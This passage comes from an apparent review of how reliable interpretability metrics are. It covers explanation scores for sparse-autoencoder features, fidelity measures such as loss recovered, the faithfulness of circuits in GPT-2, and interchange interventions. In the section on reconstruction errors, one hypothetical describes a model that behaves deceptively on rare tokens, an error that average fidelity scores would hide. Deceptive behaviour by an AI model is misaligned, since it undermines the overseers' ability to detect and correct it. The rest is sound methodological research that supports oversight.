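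They used four scores, called simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. To measure purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept. Purity is high if the passages that express the concept are also the ones that activate the feature most.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

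The variance between features reflects the lasting differences that researchers want to measure. The variance within features reflects how much a feature's score changes when the measurement is repeated. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the intraclass correlation is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. If the standard deviation within features rises to 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. Below 0.5, the variance within features is larger than the variance between them. Estimates can be slightly negative when features differ less than expected from noise alone.

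Detection was fairly consistent between the two explaining models (0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus) and between wordings (0.82 and 0.93), but much less so between draws of examples (0.18 and 0.07). Fuzzing's consistency stayed below 0.35 in every comparison, even between wordings with the same meaning.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation comes from each choice. In the table below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

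| | Body of text | Draw of examples | Explaining model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% / 39% | 50% / 47% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 5% | 2% / 3% |
| Detection | 60% / 46% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 9% | 8% / 13% | 1% / 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48% / 29% | 11% / 8% | 11% / 6% | 29% / 57% | 0% / 0% |
| Purity | 24% / 23% | 63% / 62% | 7% / 9% | 7% / 5% | 0% / 1% |

SAE design accounts for at most 3% in every case except detection on Apertus. This is uncomfortable because papers often use these scores to compare designs. But the percentages are rough, partly because the experiments didn't test every combination of choices. Each row also adds up to about 100% without counting lasting differences between features, so the table only compares the five choices with one another.

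The table may also make comparisons of averages look worse than they are. A paper that compares two SAEs usually averages over hundreds of features, so noise that affects each feature separately mostly cancels out. Averaging does not remove a shift that affects all the features at once, however, and some of the choices caused such shifts. On Pythia, the average simulation score for the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, although with 239 features, independent noise should have moved an average by only about 0.02. The averages on Apertus rose and fell in almost the same pattern, so the cause was probably how each draw was set up, such as the choice of test passages, rather than noise in individual features.

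The near-zero reliability values for simulation and purity partly reflect these shifts. Van der Ben and colleagues used the simplest version of the intraclass correlation for draws. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this version is misleading when whole rounds of measurement shift up or down.

For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Simulation may be especially unstable here because the published prompt calls for one prediction per passage, although the paper describes a correlation over tokens. If each correlation covered ten passages, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of 0.33; with twenty, it would be 0.23.

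### Stable averages and unstable top tens

Researchers often choose the best-explained features to study or to steer a model with, so they need to know whether the same features would rank highest again. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change which features rank highest.

Detection on Apertus is the clearest case of a stable average with an unstable ranking. The five draws had averages between 0.599 and 0.604, but the ten best features from one draw and the ten best from another shared about 0.6 features on average, as many as two random sets of ten from the 159 features would share. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the explanations but kept the same passages, about nine of the top ten features stayed in the top ten.

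The small size of the test probably explains much of this. Each detection score came from ten active and ten inactive passages, so a single verdict changes it by 0.05. The standard deviation across features was also about 0.05, so many features must have had the same score, and one or two verdicts could determine which of them made the top ten.

More passages would help. If the noise is independent, the average of n draws has a reliability of

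n × R / (1 + (n − 1) × R)

where R is the intraclass correlation for a single draw. Detection on Pythia, with an R of 0.18, would need five draws to reach 0.5. Detection on Apertus, with an R of 0.07, would need about 13.

Other studies suggest that these scores aren't always so noisy. In Paulo and Belrose's tests of 56 features, fuzzing scores correlated at 0.71 with detection scores and at 0.69 with people's success at the intruder puzzle. Scores that were almost pure noise could not correlate so strongly unless the tests shared the noise by using the same passages. Changing the judge may also matter less. *C²R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. However, one judge could still consistently give higher scores than the other, because correlations don't measure differences in level.

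### Why a different body of text may change the right answer

The random draw and the wording of an explanation should not affect how interpretable a feature is. The body of text could, because a feature may really behave differently on encyclopedia articles than on computer code. The BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, whose apparent theme changed with the text, may be an example.

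Van der Ben and colleagues describe a Pythia feature whose explanation was about bacteria and infections on general web text and about computer viruses on code. Both explanations had high simulation scores. The feature may well represent infection in a broad sense. If so, each explanation is correct for the text it came from but incomplete. If the first explanation scores lower when applied to code, researchers learn something useful about it.

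They argue that this can't be the full explanation, because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, two general collections that consist largely of web text. But changing the body of text also changes the example passages, so the comparison includes sampling noise. Researchers could separate the two effects by drawing several sets of examples from each body of text. If a feature's scores agree within each body of text but not between them, the difference is probably due to the text rather than the sampling.

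### Comparing the scores of two papers

Suppose one paper reports an average detection score of 0.70 for its SAE, and another reports 0.67 for a different design. If each tested 250 features and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008. The 0.03 gap is therefore unlikely to come from which features each paper happened to sample.

Differences in evaluation settings could easily produce a gap of 0.03 between two papers' average detection scores. On Pythia, changing only the body of text moved one SAE's average score by up to 0.033. On Apertus, a single SAE averaged 0.69 in one experiment and 0.60 in another with the same body of text, explaining model and judge, but the second experiment used different features and drew its examples from a wider pool. A gap of 0.03 is therefore no reason to prefer one design, and it is even weaker evidence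 that any particular feature has a better explanation.

The same gap means more when one study tests both SAEs with the same judge and method and finds the same winner over several draws and bodies of text. Even then, the winner can depend on which score is used. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE design beat the Matryoshka design on detection (0.700 to 0.619) but lost to it on simulation (0.508 to 0.675). The scores measure different things, so this reversal isn't necessarily noise. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that an explanation naming the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

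Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws before they compare designs. Their suggested minimum is an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and a top ten that overlaps at least twice as much as chance would predict. Twice chance is a low bar, since in the detection test on Apertus it would mean having little more than one feature in common. They also provide a reporting checklist:

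- the name, size and subject matter of the body of text
- the number of activating examples and how researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explaining model
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist doesn't include the judge or how researchers choose and highlight the inactive passages. Chen's results are a good reason to add both, along with the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. A paper could complete the current checklist and pass the stability test even if its passages give away the answers, because a clue that appears in every draw makes scores more stable.

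## Fidelity of stand-in models and reconstructions

A fidelity metric measures how closely a simplified stand-in for a model, or for one of its layers, reproduces the original's outputs or activations. Unlike an explanation score, which tests one description at a time, it doesn't require anyone to judge a text, so generous judges and clues in the test passages are not a problem. But when fidelity is reported as a percentage, the score depends on what counts as 0%, and a common choice is so low that a poor stand-in can score above 90%. A stand-in can also match the original closely while working in a different way.

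### Surrogate models

LIME, a method from 2016, explains a single prediction without looking inside the model. It makes many variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to those outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original input. If the surrogate is a weighted sum, its weights suggest which parts of the input mattered.

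The simplest measure of surrogate fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the original model. Suppose a bank's network flags 50 of 1,000 payments as fraud. A surrogate that always answers "not fraud" agrees with the network on 950 payments, so its fidelity is 95%, although it gives no information about what makes the network flag a payment. A more useful surrogate might flag 30 of those 50 payments and 40 that the network does not. It agrees with the network on only 940 payments, so its fidelity is lower, at 94%.

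Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the useful surrogate (78%) above the constant answer (50%). *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses another strict measure, R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for. A constant answer scores an R² of at most 0.

In one case in *s-LIME* (2022), LIME produced a surrogate that predicted a constant, because the neighbourhood around the input was so narrow that nearly all the weight fell on the input itself. Very wide neighbourhoods can inflate fidelity too. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), fidelity came close to 100% when the variations were widely spread, because the surrogate then always got the explained input right. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured fidelity within a chosen distance of each input and found that LIME's surrogates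 fitted less well near the input, because more distant parts of the data had influenced them.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

An SAE's reconstruction is a stand-in for the activations at one layer. Researchers usually report two fidelity metrics for it. The first compares the reconstruction with the activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

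A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the mean activation scores 0.

The second metric checks whether the model still works. Researchers insert the reconstruction into the model, let the later layers run as usual, and measure the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, define the score as

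loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0, and using the SAE's reconstruction gives 3.3. The score is (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.7 / 9.0, or 97%.

That sounds almost perfect, mainly because zeroing wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so the zeroed model in this example is worse than random guessing. A model that ignored the context and predicted every token from its overall frequency would count as 50% recovered if its loss were 7.5. The seemingly small rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter, taking the geometric average.

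A less destructive baseline gives a lower score for the same SAE. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activations with their mean instead of zero. If using the mean gave a loss of 5.0 in the invented example, the SAE would have recovered 1.7 / 2.0, or 85%.

### Damage expressed as lost training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, pointed out this problem and proposed a stricter measure based on training compute. Language models of the same family reach lower losses when trained with more compute, so the measure is how much compute would produce an unmodified model with the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. In the invented example, if it takes ten times the compute to get from 3.3 to 3.0, the model with the SAE has the same loss as one trained with 10% of the original compute.

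Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Inserting the SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% against the zeroed baseline. They reported this score only in a footnote.

The 10% figure can sound worse than it is because returns to compute diminish. A small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in training compute, and a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute is still capable. Converting loss to compute also requires losses for a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outside researchers rarely have for the largest models.

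*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still quotes the 10% figure, but recent SAE papers tend to use other measures. In *Gemma Scope 2*, which presents Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report the plain rise in loss and the share of variance left unexplained. They add that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports the plain rise. This measure does not use a baseline that could make the result look better, but readers need to know how much a rise of, say, 0.1 matters for the model being studied.

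Some papers still use the zeroed baseline, including *Aligned Training* (2026). *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes loss-recovered values close to 1 as "near-lossless reconstruction", a description that would fit the GPT-4 SAE's 98.2%.

### Scores above 100%

Loss recovered can exceed 100%, because inserting an SAE sometimes lowers the loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that one version of its method brings the loss 0.206 below the original model's, and presents this effect as new to SAE research. *Prisma* (2025) had already found it in some layers of image models and suggested that the SAE may be removing noise.

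Whatever the cause, the result shows that loss measures how well the stand-in predicts the text, not how well it imitates the model. If the original gives the correct token a probability of 60% and the stand-in gives it 70%, the loss on that token falls from 0.51 to 0.36. The stand-in gets a better score even though its output differs from the original's. A faithful stand-in would also reproduce the model's mistakes. Gains on some tokens can also hide damage on others, because the score is an average.

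KL divergence avoids this by comparing the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens, so any change counts as an error. *C²R* reports both KL divergence and loss recovered. Every SAE design it compared except Matryoshka scored 100% or more on loss recovered at the sparsity levels tested, so that measure could hardly distinguish between those designs.

### One direction with most of the variance

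Variance explained has a different weakness, which Delisle and Tan (2026) measured in ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In such models, a few entries of the activations take enormous values at a few tokens. These massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the other directions.

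Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The two figures are consistent because only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside that direction, and a third of 0.11% is about 0.04%. An SAE that perfectly reconstructed only the dominant direction would still explain about 99.9% of the total variance.

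The size of the distortion depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the overall unexplained share. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan find that this ratio is 10.9 on the raw activations but 1.03 after they rescale each activation as OpenAI did in training. For Qwen Scope, another public collection, the median ratio is about 99. At the layers where Delisle and Tan tried leaving out the most extreme 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

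The model uses the dominant direction to control attention, so a stand-in has to include it. Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the remaining variance by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but the gain was under 5% on the other models.

### Different parts with the same reconstruction

Reconstructing an activation closely doesn't show that an SAE has found the features the model itself uses, because many different sets of features can add up to the same activation. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) nevertheless treats a higher loss-recovered score as showing that an SAE has captured the features most important to the model's predictions.

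A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the activation is (1, 0). An SAE can rebuild it from one feature pointing along (1, 0), or from two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 0.625. The second entries of the pair cancel, and the weighted sum is again (1, 0). Infinitely many other pairs also rebuild the activation with zero error.

Delisle and Tan found this with the dominant direction. They trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and ranked each feature by how much deleting it raised the loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

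The features at the top of the ranking looked important partly because they cancelled each other. Deleting (0.8, 0.6) from the pair above leaves (0.5, −0.375), with a second entry that the original activation did not have. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from deleting the whole feature.

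They then trained the GPT-2 SAEs with an added penalty on large feature strengths. In the two-dimensional case, such a penalty favours the single feature, whose strength is 1, over the pair, whose strengths add up to 1.25. The share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. Measuring fidelity and sparsity would therefore hardly reveal whether an SAE's most important features recur across runs. Agreement between runs is still evidence only of reliability, not of validity.

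Two reconstructions can also have the same error but lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example. If one number in an activation encodes a text's language and the other its sentiment, one SAE might blur the language and another might blur the sentiment, with equal error and sparsity. Only the SAE that blurs the language would be useful for studying sentiment.

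An SAE with a separate dictionary entry for every possible activation would be a lookup table. Gao and colleagues note that it would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time and be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Real SAEs are far smaller, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs can explain about 71% of the variance in artificial activations while missing most of the features used to build them.

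### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAE errors are partly predictable, so even a small error matters more than random noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a simple linear formula to predict each error from the original activation in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The formula typically accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15–72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

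The predictable part of an SAE's error probably includes features the SAE has not yet learned, which a larger dictionary could pick up. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose SAEs did, and that this error had less linear structure. A general-purpose SAE with a good average score may therefore still cover a specialist subject poorly.

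The unpredictable part of the SAE error may be harder to eliminate. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, it stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, if the number of active features was fixed. When they trained new SAEs on this part, the features were less interpretable than those from the predictable part. It still affects the model's performance, because both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

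How harmful SAE errors appear depends on what they are compared with. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared SAE errors with changes along the line between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes, and changes in most random directions are unusually harmless.

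An average can also hide an error that matters for safety. Suppose a model behaves deceptively on one token in 10,000, and an SAE drops the information behind this behaviour, raising the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss would rise by only 0.0003, which would lower the loss-recovered score in the earlier example by about 0.003 percentage points. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

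### Comparisons under fixed conditions

Fidelity is still a necessary check, though a low score is more informative than a high one. If inserting an SAE badly damages the model's predictions, the SAE has lost something the model uses, and even a full list of its features would be an incomplete account of that layer.

When SAEs are compared on the same model, layer and text, the choice of baseline doesn't change their ranking, because the original and baseline losses are constant and the SAE with the lowest loss always scores highest. Comparing scores between models can be misleading. A rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 counts as 97% recovered if zeroing the layer gives a loss of 12, but as 94% if it gives 8. A fair comparison also requires similar sparsity, because reconstruction gets easier as more features are active. Karvonen and colleagues met these conditions by training over 200 SAEs on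 the same layers of two models and comparing the SAE designs across a range of sparsity levels.

Even under fixed conditions, the two fidelity metrics can rank SAEs differently. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of a Pythia model at once. Its new design explained less variance than standard SAEs at every sparsity level, but raised the loss less when each layer's SAE worked from the original model's activations. The best result was a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

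*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the best argument for keeping reconstruction error. Chanin repeatedly measured several SAEs during training, and none of the other SAEBench scores he tested separated them as clearly and steadily as reconstruction error did.

Karvonen and colleagues call fidelity at a given sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". Matryoshka SAEs recovered less of the loss than some other designs but came first on five of SAEBench's eight measures at the usual sparsity levels. Chanin's audit weakens this evidence because he advises against using two of those five, one of which gives SAEs worse scores the longer they train. The remaining three test whether single features match labelled concepts, whether general features fail on cases that more specific features have taken over, and whether editing features can change one fact about a subject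 without disturbing others.

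## Faithfulness of circuits and success of interventions

To test whether a circuit performs its task, researchers ablate every component outside it and measure how well the circuit still does the task. Another test changes one internal variable and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Because both tests intervene on the model, they can give better evidence about what it uses than a match between activations and a description. But researchers choose what replaces the ablated activations and how freely to search for the variable, and those choices can turn a poor result into a nearly perfect one.

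### How a GPT-2 circuit scored 87%

The general formula for a circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − ablated baseline) / (full model's score − ablated baseline)

where the ablated baseline is the score with everything ablated. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, so an unusually bad baseline inflates it in the same way.

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

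"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the model by the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. The full model averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The circuit averages 0.46 less, so it scores 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. This ratio assumes a baseline of zero, which is reasonable if the ablated model has no preference between the names. If the ablated model still favoured the right name by 1.0, subtracting that baseline from both numbers would give the same circuit a score of 2.10 / 2.56, or 82%.

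Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They didn't use zero because it is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. Averaging removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what these sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that. They also left all the MLP layers, the other main type of component in a transformer, running normally. The 87% therefore measures how well 26 heads choose between two names when the rest of the model supplies the grammatical information.

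"Interpretability in the Wild" does not treat a high faithfulness percentage as sufficient. Ablating all the heads that copy the name lowered the model's score by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still omit heads that the model would use if others were removed. To look for such omissions, the paper removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares their scores. The scores stayed close when the removed heads were chosen at random or were all of one type. But when an algorithm searched for the selection that made the scores differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score.

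A simpler circuit without the backup heads was at least as faithful as the final one. Removing parts at random showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, which its faithfulness score had not shown.

Some of the best evidence for the circuit comes from predicting the model's errors rather than from a faithfulness score. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a clause that mentions Mary again, the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). They acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

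### How far the percentage moves

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same kind of ablation. It then measured the faithfulness of the same circuit again with small changes to the method.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
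| Insert activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Test on sentences that name John first instead of Mary | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. The version of the test that best matches their description gives a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The ablated parts must therefore have been reducing that preference. Miller and colleagues note that a result like this would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include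 different connections.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. The separate percentages are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. These per-sentence percentages become extreme when the full model barely favours either name, because the calculation then divides by almost zero. A few sentences in Miller and colleagues' data scored tens of thousands of percent.

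Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids those extremes but hides how much the sentences differ. In the invented case, 90% describes neither sentence. In the real data, the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

The order of the names also affects the faithfulness of circuits found by automated search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for GPT-2 circuits that contain 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on sentences that name Mary first scored −0.12 on Mary-first sentences and 0.20 on John-first sentences. A circuit found on John-first sentences scored −0.25 on Mary-first sentences and 0.12 on John-first sentences. Both circuits scored higher on John-first sentences, and the circuit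 found on Mary-first sentences scored highest there. A faithfulness score can evidently depend more on the test sentences than on whether the circuit was found on sentences of the same kind.

To test whether one kind of ablation is right, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the signal to zero removes the positions and makes the connection look essential.

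Earlier researchers tested three automated search methods on these models, and none fully recovered the circuit treated as correct. That reference circuit was based on ablation with zeros, but the methods inserted activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the methods' type of ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Some faithfulness scores differ because researchers are asking different questions about the circuit. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing activations with zeros if the GPT-2 circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and with averages if that decision is taken as given. Researchers who state which question they are asking can defend the score they report. They can't defend the order of averaging or the number of sentences averaged in the same way, because neither choice depends on what the circuit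 is supposed to do.

### When the conclusion changes too

It would matter less that the percentage changes if researchers still reached the same conclusion about the model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether they do, with the EU's AI Act in mind, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Such a document is of little use if another competent analyst, using the same software on the same model, would have explained the model differently.

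Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the same indirect-object task, and varied seven choices:

- the method for finding the circuit
- the type of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
- the metric for scoring the circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale preregistered a 20% threshold for the share of analysis pairs that lead to different claims. Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule, and 73.2% of the pairs among them led to different claims.

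The claims were very coarse. A fixed program labelled each circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. That gives nine possible claims, and if all nine were equally common, 89% of pairs would differ. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers.

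Mahale considers these two claims contradictory, but they may partly describe the same mechanism at different sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. By the published counts, about a quarter of all pairs consisted of a circuit of 10 connections and one of at least 5,000. These two would probably get different labels even if the large circuit contained the small one. Differences in size also lower the measured overlap. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined connections in common, but a circuit of 10 connections contained in one of 10,000 has an overlap of just 0.1%.

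Mahale finds that some disagreement remains without these differences in size. When the claim names only the layers, 57% of pairs still differ. When the comparison is also limited to circuits of equal size, this falls to 27%, still above the preregistered threshold. Random circuits of equal size disagree more often (42%, with the size label kept), so the discovered circuits contain some information.

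Another possible defence is that different circuits can carry out the same computation. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right and found that they agreed barely more often than chance (kappa = 0.015). But the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give, and circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to agree more often than chance.

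Such weak circuits probably passed because of one metric, comprehensiveness, which accounted for over half of the remaining analyses. Only 13 of the 3,960 analyses that used it were rejected. In other work, this metric measures how much removing the explanation harms performance. By that measure, ten connections can score well because the task depends on them, even if they cannot perform it on their own.

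The 73% figure probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree, because they would reject a circuit that can't do the task. But weak circuits don't explain all of the disagreement. Among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, 51–57% of equal-sized pairs still led to different claims. Standardising a single choice would not eliminate the disagreement either, since fixing the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, only reduced the overall figure to 59%. Mahale has so far tested one model and one task.

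### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows where a computation happens. To test what is being computed, researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and try to change one of those variables inside the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the example of two-digit addition, where a model might store whether the last digits produce a carry:

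1. The model adds 27 and 64. The last digits produce a carry, and the answer is 91.
2. The model adds 18 and 11, which doesn't involve a carry.
3. Researchers take the part of the activation that supposedly stores the carry from the second run and insert it into the first.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 81, the result of adding 27 and 64 but forgetting the carry.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Its success rate, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude.

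A variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers need a way to find it. The best-known method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activations that places the variable along one or a few directions. It adjusts the rotation until the swaps succeed, so it directly optimises the result that researchers later report. Testing on new examples guards against some of the resulting inflation. The remaining risk depends on how flexible the mapping from activations to variables is.

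### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is a mapping under which every swap succeeds. The main further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it.

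If every input produces a unique activation, the activation identifies the input. An unrestricted mapping can then in effect look up both inputs, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. Researchers then credit the network with a computation that the mapping performed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also used networks that couldn't do the task. They tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible neural network as the mapping, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time on untrained models of every size. They also succeeded over 80% of the time on a small untrained network whose task has only two possible answers.

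Flexible mappings do not always succeed in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first part of the input, accuracy stayed around 50%, apparently because the mapping was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from a limited number of examples.

One reply is to restrict the mapping. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues allowed only rotations, accuracy on the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. This is a reason to prefer rotations, but the researchers say they can't formally justify that intuition. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even rotations may learn part of the task.

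Allowing only rotations assumes that networks store concepts along straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in any other way, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The restriction may therefore miss little, but researchers who search only for straight directions are unlikely to discover exceptions.

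The other reply is to test whether the mapping generalises. In the indirect-object experiment, the flexible mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when none of the names had appeared in training. A mapping that captured how the model represents the order of the names should have worked with any names, so this test can expose memorisation that an ordinary test set misses.

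### Linear mappings that join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* shows that a linear mapping can also mislead. English verbs don't change with the gender of the subject, but a language model may have one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A mapping that joins the two directions lets researchers insert the activation for "woman" and get a plural verb, as if the model used the subject's gender to choose the verb form.

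Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a mapping in Pythia-1B. They also prove that one exists whenever a model has two such directions and the inputs are separated clearly enough, even if the model never uses the two together. Their experiments used a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Plain rotations were less successful, but the researchers prove that rotations can also give misleading results under stricter conditions.

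The gender rule is harmless because nobody would believe it. The carry in addition is more worrying because a benchmark for interpretability methods lists it as a plausible variable. Using the mapping on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activation that controls whether the model adds or drops a carry. When they removed this part, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Swapping this part can therefore change the answer, but the model apparently doesn't normally rely on it to add. The researchers note that other components could have compensated for the removal.

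To recognise these cases, they also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the false gender rule, the direction that separates the sentences is at right angles to the direction that changes the verb.

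### Makelov and colleagues' illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) started the dispute over such cases when they argued, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that a swap along a single direction can succeed by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns its input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which always equals x. The first number has no influence on the output.

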